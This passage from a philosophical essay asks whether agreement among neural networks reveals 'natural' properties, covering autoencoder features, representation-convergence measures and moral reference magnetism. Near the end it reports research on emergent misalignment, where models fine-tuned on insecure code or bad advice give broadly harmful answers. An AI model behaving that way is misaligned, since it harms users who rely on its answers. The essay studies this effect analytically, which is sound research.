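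The effect of seeds makes such comparisons hard to interpret. If two autoencoders trained on one model share only 30% or 42% of their features, a similar figure for two models doesn't show that the models differ. A good match may also come from the method. Nikita Balagansky and colleagues matched autoencoder features between neighbouring layers of the Gemma 2 models. The team that had trained them later told Paulo and Belrose that all the autoencoders had started from the same seed, and Paulo and Belrose suspect that the success depended on this.

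### The case for neurons

If autoencoders give different answers on each run, neurons are an alternative, since we can list them without training anything else. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, and helped introduce the idea of superposition. Counting each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

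On this view, many apparent mixtures arise because a neuron comes to respond to neighbouring cases during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports a different explanation for the neuron for cats and cars, which Cammarata now thinks responds to a V shape that both share.

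In the Anthropic study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases, and that its contribution means roughly the same thing at most layers. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's neurons are as sparse a set of features as an autoencoder's. These findings remove much of the original reason for preferring autoencoders to neurons.

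The critics are right, though, that they don't amount to understanding a model. *Media Monitor* also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's argument little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the workings of the best models. Researchers also disagree about how few neurons matter at a time. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron outputs studied in one Qwen model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same error limit to 23 models. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed for each word or fragment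 rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Needing so many neurons makes a full account of any one prediction very long, but it doesn't contradict the 90% figure, which concerns what each neuron does.

For our purposes, the 90% figure has a different weakness. Cammarata and Tigges and colleagues both acknowledge that whether a neuron has one job depends on what counts as one concept. We would say that a neuron for chavens has two jobs, because cherries and ravens have so little in common, but someone who thought of chavens as a single kind of thing would say it has one. To count a neuron's jobs, we must already know which inputs are alike, which is what we wanted to use the detector to learn.

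Even a neuron with a single function may respond to an unnatural property. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that promotes the word "John" both in a passage about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's function is clear, but the two subjects share only a name. A ranking of neurons would count "is about something called John" as a basic property because the model was trained to predict words.

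Moreover, the list of neurons is definite only for a given model. Cammarata trained versions of an image network that differed in size by a factor of 300, and found that small ones had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while large ones had neurons for specific cars. This is much like feature splitting, except that the engineer chooses the size of the network rather than of the dictionary.

### What counts as the same representation

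Even if we agree on the features, we can't compare them without deciding which differences between two representations matter. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the claim that models represent concepts as directions is incomplete without that decision. The changes we allow to a representation determine which facts about it stay the same.

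| Changes that leave the representation "the same" | Facts that survive |
|---|---|
| shifting, rotating or reflecting it | distances and lengths |
| also enlarging or shrinking it evenly | angles, ratios of distances and nearest neighbours |
| also stretching it unevenly or slanting it | straight lines, and which points lie between which |

Rescaling one coordinate can reverse the rankings given by measures of naturalness that rely on distance. Suppose a network represents things as pairs of numbers. The instances of one property are at (0, 0) and (3, 0), and those of another are at (0, 0) and (0, 2). The first property has a spread of 3 and the second a spread of 2, so the second is more compact. If we halve the first number in every pair, the spreads become 1.5 and 2, and the first is more compact. Graham Oddie's proposal avoids this problem because a convex region remains convex under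 every change in the table, but it only separates convex properties from the rest and doesn't rank them.

Sparse autoencoders depend on distances too, because they minimise squared error. If we multiply one number in every representation by ten, an error in that number counts a hundred times as much, so training favours devoting more features to it. Yao and colleagues note that only the changes in the first row of the table preserve the reconstruction error. The penalty on *z* is more restrictive still. In general, only reordering the features or changing their signs preserves it.

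Yao and colleagues object to using the numbers in a trained network as they are. They argue that some of those numbers are arbitrary, because different weights can compute exactly the same function. To determine how much one word should influence another, a language model multiplies two lists, a query and a key, entry by entry and adds up the results. If we adjust the weights to halve the first entry of every key and double the first entry of every query, the totals stay the same, but the angle between the keys (1, 0) and (1, 1) grows from 45 degrees to about 63. The angle is a fact about one set of weights, so anyone drawing a more general conclusion from it has to show that it recurs across training runs.

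The transformations we allow play the same role as translations between languages did earlier. Treating all invertible changes as harmless is like accepting every reference machine. It leaves few comparisons, but they hold whichever machine or transformation we choose. Insisting on particular distances gives a full ranking, as machines A and B each did for green and grue, but we then have to justify those distances.

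A trained network has one advantage over an abstract theory of description length: its architecture favours neurons over other directions in the same layer, whereas nothing in the mathematics of computation favours one universal machine. We can reorder the neurons without changing what the network computes, but we generally can't replace them with mixtures of one another, because each neuron applies its activation function separately. The neurons therefore serve as something like a vocabulary for the network. But Lewis chose the predicates of his canonical language for their naturalness, and a network's neurons exist because an engineer chose an architecture and training made them useful.

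## Whether agreement between models is evidence of naturalness

A feature that appears in only one network may be an accident of its training, so researchers have looked for what separately trained networks have in common. In 2024 Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola reported that as image models and language models get better at their tasks, they represent the same things in increasingly similar ways. They explained this with the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, the hypothesis that capable models are converging on one statistical model of the reality behind their data. If they are right, properties that many models represent should be good candidates for natural ones.

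### How to measure agreement

The individual numbers in two models' representations don't correspond, so researchers compare relations among inputs. They might give an image model a thousand photographs and a language model their captions, then check whether photographs that are close together in the first model have captions that are close together in the second.

One measure is *mutual nearest-neighbour overlap*:

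1. Run all *n* inputs through both models.
2. For each input, list the *k* other inputs with the closest representations in the first model, and make the same list for the second.
3. Divide the number of inputs that appear on both lists by *k*, and average the result over all *n* inputs.

Identical lists give a score of 1, and two unrelated models score about *k*/(*n* − 1).

*Centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, uses every pair of inputs instead of only the neighbours:

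1. For each model, make a table with a row and a column for every input. To fill a cell, multiply the two inputs' representations entry by entry and add up the products.
2. Centre each table, by subtracting from every cell the mean of its row and the mean of its column and adding back the mean of the whole table. Call the results *K*_A and *K*_B.
3. Multiply the two centred tables cell by cell and add up the products, which gives ⟨*K*_A, *K*_B⟩.
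4. Divide by the size of each table, where the size ‖*K*‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared cells.

CKA = ⟨*K*_A, *K*_B⟩ / (‖*K*_A‖ × ‖*K*_B‖)

The score is 1 if the centred tables are proportional. To see how far the two measures can differ, suppose each model uses a single number to represent each of six things.

| | cat | tiger | car | lorry | rose | tulip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
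| Model A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |

Everything has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so with *k* = 1 the overlap is a perfect 1. But CKA is only about 0.25, because in A the cats are closer to the vehicles and in B they are closer to the flowers. (With one number per input, CKA is just the squared correlation between the two rows.)

This matters for naturalness because Lewis's notion of spread depends on the larger distances. In A, the four living things have a spread of 21 and the four things that move about have a spread of 11. In B, the spreads are 11 and 21. Two models can therefore agree about every nearest neighbour and still differ on which of two properties is more compact.

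### Whether agreement grows with scale

Huh and colleagues relied mainly on neighbour overlap, but raw CKA scores also rise as models get larger. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) suspected that size alone was inflating the scores. Larger models have wider representations, and CKA between two wide representations is well above zero even when they are unrelated. With 1,024 inputs, the expected score for unrelated representations is about 0.10 if both vary along 100 effective dimensions, and about 0.49 if they vary along 500. Larger models also have more layers, which gives them more chances of a high score because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match.

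To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that each photograph had a random partner, and recomputed the best match. After many shuffles, they took the score that only 5% of them exceeded as a threshold τ, and rescaled the real score *s* so that anything at or below the threshold counts as zero:

calibrated score = max(0, (*s* − τ) / (1 − τ))

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of an image model and a language model, using 1,024 captioned images. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The models' representations matched in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. The researchers therefore proposed an *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, on which models converge on shared neighbourhoods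 but not on a shared overall geometry.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the calibration can remove a real trend. The chance level of neighbour overlap is the same in every layer, but for CKA it depends on the layer's effective dimension. The calibration shuffles the inputs and takes the best match over all layers, so the layers with the highest chance level set the threshold, even if the best real match comes from other layers. If that chance level grows faster with model size than the real score does, the calibrated trend disappears or reverses. They measured the trend in four families of language models as the rank correlation between CKA and model size.

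| Family | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. Two of the families had only three sizes each, so their trends are weak evidence on their own. But the reply seems right on the main point, that the loss of the CKA trend doesn't show that global geometry fails to converge, and whether it converges is still open.

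Some of the other measurements by Shi and colleagues should worry both sides. Huh and colleagues limited extreme values in the representations before scaling them all to the same length. In the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models, the trends were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap with both steps, but −1.00 and −0.92 with scaling alone. A detector of naturalness should not depend on an arbitrary coding choice, yet here a routine choice about data preparation determines whether larger models agree more or less.

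The amount of agreement is also modest. With 256 images and ten neighbours, the median overlap between image models and language models was 0.091, or fewer than one shared neighbour in ten, compared with about 0.039 by chance. With 16,384 images it was 0.0085, compared with about 0.0006 by chance. Both results are above chance, and the larger set is a harder test because it contains more close competitors for each place among the nearest neighbours. But "converging on the same representation" overstates the similarity of models that disagree about most of an image's nearest neighbours.

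Some agreement between models may not come from learning. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 reasoning problems to 14 language models and to untrained copies with random weights. The average CKA between two models was 0.864 for the untrained copies and 0.612 for the trained models. Neighbour overlap was also higher for the untrained copies, at 0.592 against 0.435. They conclude that much of the similarity comes from shared architecture and that learning makes models less similar.

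This doesn't refute the result about neighbours, which concerned image models and language models of increasing ability. The CKA figures are also uncorrected for chance, but chance can't explain the neighbour overlap, since unrelated models would score about 0.006 with 800 problems and five neighbours. Presumably untrained networks of similar design group texts by superficial features, such as the final word, that affect all of them alike. Shuffling wouldn't correct for this, because it tests whether two models respond similarly to the same inputs, which untrained models can also do.

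### What the models share

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the disagreement over neighbours and CKA mixes two questions: whether to compare nearby inputs or the whole collection, and whether to require only the same links between inputs or also the same distances. To test links across the whole collection, the paper compares minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect every input. The overlap between trees generally grew with the models' ability, even after calibration, and it weakened as the test required closer agreement about distances. The paper concludes that models converge on relations at both scales. But Shi and colleagues found that links between nearest neighbours make up about 88% of the links that two trees share, so the trees mostly repeat the neighbour test.

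Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose why models agree more about which objects are neighbours than about the distances between them. They suggest that each object has a few attributes, and that models agree on which attributes it has but weight them differently. Two objects that share many attributes will then be neighbours in every good model, while the distance between them varies with the weights. To test this, they trained sparse autoencoders on various models and compared the resulting lists of active features. These lists often matched better between image and text models than the original representations did.

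A detector of naturalness has to rank properties, and a similarity score for two whole models doesn't do that. To rank them, we would have to match individual features across models, with the difficulties over seeds and dictionaries described in the previous section. Bangachev and colleagues found that models agree more about frequent words than about rare ones. The error seems to be inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, so a word a hundred times rarer would have ten times the error. How much models agree about something therefore partly reflects how often people mention it.

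### Molecules and materials

Captioned photographs are a poor test of naturalness because we have no agreed list of the properties that models ought to find in them. We know much more about which properties matter in molecules and materials, since atomic number, mass and charge figure in well-established laws. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models, most of them trained on molecules, materials or proteins. Some models read a molecule as a line of text that encodes its atoms and bonds, and others read the positions of its atoms in space. These two kinds of model agreed with each other more than any image model and language model did in the original work on the Platonic hypothesis. Materials models that predicted energies more accurately were also more similar to the most accurate model.

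This is the most encouraging evidence for a detector so far, because the agreement holds when the input format changes. The change is fairly small, though, because the molecules in that test were all close to their lowest-energy shapes. For such molecules, the list of bonds nearly determines where the atoms are, so the two formats carry almost the same information.

Two further results from Edamadaka and colleagues make the agreement harder to interpret. When they grouped the models by similarity, training data mattered more than architecture. For example, MACE was far from a model with a very similar design, because one had been trained on small molecules and the other on materials. They also tested models on molecules unlike those most of the models had been trained on. Nearly all the models then produced almost the same representations, which contained little information about the molecules.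 By global measures the models agreed more than they did on familiar materials, and at least one made larger errors. High agreement can therefore be a sign that models are missing the same information.

The similarity scores also don't show what the models have in common. Two models will agree if both organise materials by atomic number, but also if both organise them by how often each element occurs in a shared database.

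### The case for the inference

Dorr and Hawthorne describe a version of reference magnetism on which agreement between models looks like the right kind of evidence for naturalness. It says that the more natural a property is, the easier it is to refer to, other things equal. A property is hard to refer to if speakers succeed only when the details of their usage are exactly right, and easy if many different patterns of usage would do. As a first approximation, then, the easier properties are those that speakers refer to in more possible worlds. We can't simply count the worlds, because there are infinitely many, but we could borrow one of the measures that physicists already use over sets of physically possible worlds. Dorr and Hawthorne present this as part of the role that Lewis gave naturalness, and do not commit themselves to the view that anything plays the whole role.

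If the thesis is true, independent learners should pick out natural properties more often than gerrymandered ones, so a property's recurrence across learners would be evidence that it is natural. Separately trained models would be a rough sample of the thinkers across possible worlds, but a very biased one. The models were all built by humans within a few years, their makers copy one another's designs, and the training data mostly reflect human interests.

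The thesis also has difficulties of its own. Lewis counted exact masses as perfectly natural, but it is hard to refer to having a mass of exactly three grams. If the metal bar that once defined the kilogram had been very slightly heavier, "three grams" would have stood for a different property. Physics may also flourish in few possible worlds, in which case more communities could have a word like "bald" than a word for electrons. Dorr and Hawthorne answer by counting only *determinate* reference, which excludes "bald" because its boundary is vague. It is unclear what the equivalent of determinate reference would be for neural networks. Networks trained on photographs surely have features for baldness far more often than features for electrons, and we can't exclude the baldness features for being imprecise, because most features are imprecise.

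Another argument adapts the *no-miracles argument* for scientific realism, which Putnam made famous in the 1970s. According to that argument, the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least approximately true. One could similarly say that it would be a miracle if networks predicted new cases well while dividing up the world in ways unrelated to its real divisions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) come close to this in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They hold that training data inherit structure from the laws of nature, and that models generalise to the extent that they learn this structure. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, adds that if networks discover real patterns, we should expect different architectures to converge.

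However, a network's success would not be a miracle if it used divisions that are real but not the most natural, as the orbit network did with its ellipses. Culcu's conditional also goes from discovery to convergence. To detect naturalness, we have to infer discovery from convergence, and whether we can do so depends on what else makes models converge.

If success explained agreement, we would also expect models to agree most where they succeed. Usama and Chang found the reverse overall. Average CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that models that succeed at arithmetic have to work in similar ways because it allows few correct methods, while other problems allow many. They offered this explanation after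 seeing the result, but it points to a more defensible version of the no-miracles argument, in which agreement supports naturalness where there are few ways to succeed.

### Shared data and shared architecture

Many large models learn from overlapping collections of internet text and images. Usama and Chang report that Zeyu Li and others have shown that overlap in datasets and tasks is a cause of similar representations. The results on word frequency and on MACE also support this conclusion.

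Architecture can matter even when models learn to predict the same things. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained networks to predict what happens next in five simulated environments. The predictors all had the same design but received input from different image encoders. With transformer encoders, including ones trained by quite different methods, the predictors' neighbourhoods mostly became more like those of a reference model during training. With a ResNet encoder, an older design, they did not clearly become more similar.

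The ResNet version's low similarity to the reference model seems to come from the encoder's design, or something else about how it was trained, rather than from a lack of ability. Although it planned worst in four of the five environments, in the maze it planned slightly better than three of the transformer versions and was still the least similar to the reference model.

### How much agreement is worth

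A short calculation with invented numbers shows why shared data matter so much. Suppose that 1% of the properties on some list are natural, and that a trained model has a feature for any given natural property with probability 0.8 and for any given unnatural one with probability 0.2. Finding a feature for a property in one model multiplies the odds that the property is natural by 0.8/0.2 = 4, from 1:99 to 4:99.

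If the models are independent, each further model with the feature multiplies the odds by 4 again, so after *m* models the odds are

4^*m* / 99

At the other extreme, suppose the models share their training data and the data alone determine which features they acquire. Once we have examined one model, we know which features the others have, so examining them gives us no further evidence of naturalness.

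| Models with the feature | Probability that the property is natural, if models are independent | The same, if shared data determine the features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 14% | 4% |
| 3 | 39% | 4% |
| 5 | 91% | 4% |

Real models fall somewhere between these columns, but even partly shared data limits how much evidence their agreement can provide. Let *c* be the probability that the shared data would produce a given unnatural property in every model. Agreement can't multiply the odds that a property is natural by more than 1/*c*, however many models agree. If *c* is 5%, the limit is 20, and the probability that the property is natural can't rise above about 17%. Training more models on the same data wouldn't raise this limit, but using a second, independent dataset could.

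The same reasoning applies to anything else the models have in common, including people's choices about what to photograph. The world is also a common cause, since all the data come from it, and this is why natural properties have a good chance of recurring across models. But agreement favours naturalness only to the extent that the other common causes are less likely to produce that agreement.

### The disjunction problem

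Even perfect agreement between independent models would not settle which property they agree about. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make this objection using the *disjunction problem*, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about the mind. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog, and also when they see a horse on a dark night. We want to say that the state represents dogs and that the person mistook the horse for a dog. But if a state represents whatever causes it, then this one represents dogs-or-horses-on-dark-nights, and the person made no mistake. We could also say that the state represents something nearer to the eye, such as the pattern of light that dogs and dimly lit horses both reflect.

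Neighbour overlap and CKA can't show which of these answers is correct, because they only measure whether two models respond to inputs in similar ways. If two networks both mistake dark horses for dogs, their shared mistake raises the score. Landau and Keren conclude that the evidence for convergence is compatible with a weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

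In a well-known response, Ruth Millikan and others argue that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. On this view, it is an error when a horse triggers the state, because evolution preserved the state for its usefulness with dogs. Networks didn't evolve, but Nicholas Shea holds that learning can establish functions too. Landau and Keren therefore recommend studying how the later parts of a network use a feature. If those parts use it to predict barking, for example, a horse on a dark night will lead to a wrong prediction, which is a reason to say that the feature represents dogs.

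This helps when the candidates have different consequences for the network. But if people labelled all the training pictures, training rewarded the feature equally for indicating dogs and for indicating pictures that people call dogs. Lewis would choose dogs as the more natural candidate, but as with the feature for green or grue, that choice assumes the naturalness we wanted to detect.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

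To find out why features recur, we need a world whose laws we know, and we need to vary the data and the architecture separately. We could simulate particles with mass and charge and record them with two instruments, one tracking positions and the other measuring the energy released in collisions, each with its own characteristic fault. We would also define a gerrymandered property that is as common as charge but appears in none of the laws, such as being either charged and in the left half of the box or uncharged and in the right half.

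We would then train many networks, crossing two architectures with the two instruments, and keep untrained copies as controls. For each property, we would measure how often networks represent it and whether altering that representation changes their predictions.

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Untrained networks represent the property as often as trained ones | architecture or input format |
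| Only networks with one architecture represent it | architecture |
| Only networks that learned from one instrument represent it | the data, including the instrument's fault |
| It recurs across both architectures and both instruments, and the gerrymandered property does not | its role in the laws |

We should also repeat the experiment with charged particles made rare, to check that the result doesn't depend on how common they are. Li and colleagues came closest to this design, since they changed the encoder while keeping the predictor and the environment the same. But they compared whole representations, and in each environment all their models learned from the same simulated world through the same kind of images.

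The experiment would replace the invented 0.8 and 0.2 with measured rates. But those rates would describe properties of simulated particles. We would need a further reason to apply them to cats or money, which don't appear in any laws that anyone could program in advance.

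## Applying learned simplicity to value words

The word "harm" has at least two candidate meanings. On the first, an event harms people if it leaves them worse off than they were before. On the second, it harms them if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. We can call these the *before* candidate and the *otherwise* candidate. Let *b* be how well off someone was before an event, *a* how well off they are after it, and *o* how well off they would have been by then without it. The *before* candidate requires *a* < *b*, and the *otherwise* candidate requires *a* < *o*. If nothing else was about to change the person's situation, *o* equals *b* and the two candidates agree. They disagree only if

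*o* ≤ *a* < *b*  or  *b* ≤ *a* < *o*

The numbers below are invented.

| Event | *b* | *a* | *o* | Worse off than before | Worse off than otherwise | Ordinary verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone breaks a stranger's leg | 10 | 6 | 10 | yes | yes | harm |
| A doctor slows a disease but can't stop it | 10 | 7 | 3 | yes | no | no harm |
| Someone poisons a man whom a second poisoner was about to kill | 10 | 0 | 0 | yes | no | harm |
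| A firm buys the patent on a drug that would improve everyone's memory, and never sells it | 7 | 7 | 9 | no | yes | unclear |

Each candidate gets one of the first three cases wrong, so usage doesn't clearly favour either. On Lewis's theory, "harm" should then mean the more natural candidate, and that would settle whether the firm harmed anyone.

### What the three signals would show

Both definitions contain the same definition of being well off, so we can ignore it when we compare their lengths, even though it must be enormous. They differ only in that one uses "before" and the other uses "would otherwise have been". Defining "before" requires only an order of times, while defining "would otherwise have been" requires some account of which possibilities to compare, and probably of the laws of nature. So description length seems to favour the *before* candidate.

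*The Eligibility of Rule Utilitarianism* (Mokriski 2020) defends this way of comparing properties whose full definitions nobody knows. We typically get a property's definition in Lewis's canonical language by replacing each word in its ordinary definition with that word's canonical definition. If the words in two ordinary definitions are about equally natural, the more complex and arbitrary one will usually have the more gerrymandered canonical definition. Mokriski admits that the method fails in a language with a basic word like "gricular", meaning green or circular. The method also gives an uncertain answer about harm, because "before" and "would otherwise" may not be equally natural. If a language has a basic expression for "if that had not happened", the definitions of harm that use these two terms are about equally long. And unless their lengths differ by more than several hundred bits,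 changing the reference machine can reverse which is shorter.

Compression depends on how often the candidates come apart. Suppose a network learns to predict which events people will complain about. The *otherwise* candidate takes 400 more bits to learn, but it saves five bits on the one event in 1,000 where the candidates disagree. The network recovers the extra cost after

400 / (5 / 1,000) = 80,000

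events. With less data, the *before* candidate works as a shortcut. More patents on memory drugs would bring the switch forward without making either property more natural.

A harm feature that recurred across models would be hard to interpret. Features for the two properties respond the same way in ordinary cases, so a hundred models could appear to share a harm feature without our knowing which property it tracks. We would have to test the models on cases like the patent. If they all classified the firm as having harmed people, the explanation might be that the *otherwise* candidate is natural. It might also be that they were all trained on text about court cases, since courts commonly set damages by asking where the victim would have been without the wrong.

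### Where moral properties stand in Lewis's ranking

Even if one candidate had a clearly shorter definition, whether that mattered would depend on what kind of property harm is. Some philosophers hold that moral properties are fundamental, which would make them perfectly natural. Mokriski points out that every theory of right action would then tie for eligibility, because rightness would be perfectly natural no matter how varied right actions are. Similarly, if harm were fundamental, the two definitions would be rival accounts of which events are harms, and we could not judge harm's naturalness by their lengths.

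On a reductive view, a moral property is identical to a property that science could in principle investigate, such as maximising overall happiness. Naturalness can then help us choose between moral theories, and Mokriski compares three. Act utilitarianism, which permits an action if no alternative would produce more well-being, has a short definition but conflicts with many moral judgments. W. D. Ross's pluralism includes several independent duties, such as keeping promises, with no formula for weighing them. It fits our judgments well, but its definition of a permissible action is long and arbitrary. Mokriski argues that rule utilitarianism, which assesses rules by their consequences and actions by the rules, is promising because it does moderately well on both counts.

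That argument depends on which reduction is correct. If being permissible means being permitted by rules that some idealised person would endorse, then its naturalness depends on the definitions of that person and of endorsement rather than on which rules the person would choose, so the three theories tie again.

We may also be unable to give the definition. Williams doubts that we could define "thick" ethical terms, which both describe and evaluate, even with the vocabulary of all the special sciences. "Cruel" is a standard example, and "harm" may be another. If neither candidate has a finite definition, we can't compare them by length. Mokriski replies that one infinite definition can still be more complex or more miscellaneous than another, and that some properties, such as being a person, may have finite definitions in terms of what their instances do. The reply seems right in principle,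 but nobody has such a definition of being well off.

Lewis's measure would work best if well-being were fundamental and harm were not, because both definitions would then be only a few symbols long and we could compare them directly. But metaphysicians dispute whether well-being is fundamental, and a network's bias toward short definitions can't settle the question.

### Moral properties as magnets

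A separate argument that moral words refer to highly natural properties is based on how much disagreement they allow. In 1991 Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons imagined Moral Twin Earth, where people use the word "right" to praise and guide conduct, just as we do, but apply it to different actions. Suppose our usage best fits maximising well-being and theirs best fits obeying Kant's categorical imperative. If usage alone determined meaning, "right" would stand for different properties on the two planets, and a dispute between us and them would be a misunderstanding, yet it seems to be a real disagreement about what is right.

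Dunaway and McPherson (2016), in *Reference Magnetism as a Solution to the Moral Twin Earth Problem*, conclude that the meanings of central moral words are unusually stable. A small change in the use of "bald" would change which property it refers to, but even a large change in the use of "right" apparently would not. They argue that a good theory should explain both facts in the same way, and that reference magnetism does so. If one property is much easier to refer to than its neighbours, communities with quite different usage can all refer to it. Otherwise, reference shifts with usage.

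If this is correct, it supports the earlier argument from ease of reference to recurrence across networks. But Dunaway and McPherson's explanation works only if one candidate is far more natural than the rest. Sider (2022), in *Dasgupta's Detonation*, thinks that obeying the categorical imperative is probably no less natural than maximising well-being. In that case, naturalness can't make both communities' words refer to the same property. Sider also finds an objection by Williams to the proposal powerful, though he sees promise in making the required naturalness relative. Presumably a property could then be natural for ethics without being natural for physics. A detector for ethical words would have to measure naturalness for ethics, and a network's general ease of learning might not measure that.

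Dunaway and McPherson take degrees of naturalness as basic instead of defining them by the length of a property's definition. Mokriski objects that this leaves judgments of naturalness too unconstrained, since each theorist is likely to find their own favoured property the most natural. A measurement on networks might supply the missing constraint, but only if we already had reason to trust it for moral properties.

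Dunaway and McPherson also offer a version for readers who doubt the metaphysics, which explains why moral words *seem* to have stable meanings without assuming that they do. For example, suppose a community applies "harm" exactly as the *before* candidate requires, demands apologies and compensation for whatever it calls harm, and denies that the firm harmed anyone. Many people would say that this community disagrees with those who think the firm did cause harm. A magnet would explain this reaction, but the two candidates have such similar definitions that it is hard to believe one of them is natural enough to fix the word's meaning for everybody.

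### Why narrow training can have broad effects

The best evidence that some evaluative properties are simple for networks to represent comes from *fine-tuning*, in which engineers train an existing model further on a small, specialised dataset. Jan Betley and others fine-tuned language models on computer code with security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Edward Turner and others later produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports.

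A model fine-tuned on risky financial advice could fit the data in two ways, just as green and grue both fit the emeralds seen so far. The narrow solution is to give bad advice only about money, and the general solution is to give bad answers to everything. Anna Soligo, Turner and two colleagues compared the efficiency and stability of these solutions. Roughly, a solution is efficient if it achieves low error with small changes to the weights, and stable if disturbing those changes does little harm to its performance. These measures are close to two senses of simplicity discussed earlier: needing only small weights, and arising from many settings of the weights. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), Soligo's team found the general solution much easier to reach.

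This is the result we would expect if networks favoured natural properties. "Bad advice about money, and otherwise good advice" resembles the gerrymandered properties we have discussed, because it adds an exception to a simpler property. Soligo and colleagues had also reported that models fine-tuned on different bad datasets acquired nearly the same internal direction. The cosine similarity between these directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was mostly above 0.8.

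To look for a narrower solution, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice and varied how the size of the training steps changed over time. None of the 29 schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* gave clearly better behaviour elsewhere with a similar or lower training error. This supports the claim that the general solution is easier to find, although it covers only one model, one dataset and one type of variation. Another of the team's results is harder to explain by a simple property of badness. They fine-tuned models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones caused some too. Part of the effect may therefore come from further training in general, which can erase a model's earlier safety training.

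In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) challenge the idea of a single direction for misalignment. They extracted directions from models fine-tuned on various datasets, including one about unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote some datasets from advice into code without changing the content.

| Datasets compared | Model | Average similarity of directions |
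|---|---|---|
| bad medical advice and risky financial advice | Olmo | 0.77 |
| bad medical advice and insecure code | Olmo | −0.04 |
| bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | Qwen | 0.80 |
| bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | Qwen | 0.46 |

The direction seems to depend heavily on the format of the data. The direction learned from bad medical advice is closer to the one learned from a taste for bad music than to the one learned from the same advice in code, and the opposite should hold if the direction stood for harmfulness. Changing the format without changing the content also roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers. In the Olmo model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, removing that model's own direction reduced the rate from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the direction taken from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%.

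Li and colleagues also tested how far the misalignment spreads. For each of 822 questions from real users, they measured the distance between the original model's representation of the question and its average representation of the training data. After fine-tuning, questions further from the training data tended to get less harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07.

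These results don't refute the comparison of narrow and general solutions, because a solution can be broader than its training domain, and easier to reach than a narrow one, without covering every domain equally. But the results weaken the case that the network has found a natural evaluative property, because whatever it has learned fades with distance from the training domain and changes with the format. The "evilness" scores also came from another language model, and their rank correlation with human scores was only 0.60.

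Simplicity may also fail to settle what "harm" means. People who follow bad medical advice usually end up worse off than they were before and than they would otherwise have been. A direction learned from such data could be simple, broad and present in every model, and still leave open whether the firm with the patent harmed anyone.

### Searching for truth without an answer key

Fine-tuning starts from examples that people have chosen as bad. A detector that could find an evaluative property without such examples would be more impressive. Researchers have tried this with truth, where we can often check the result.

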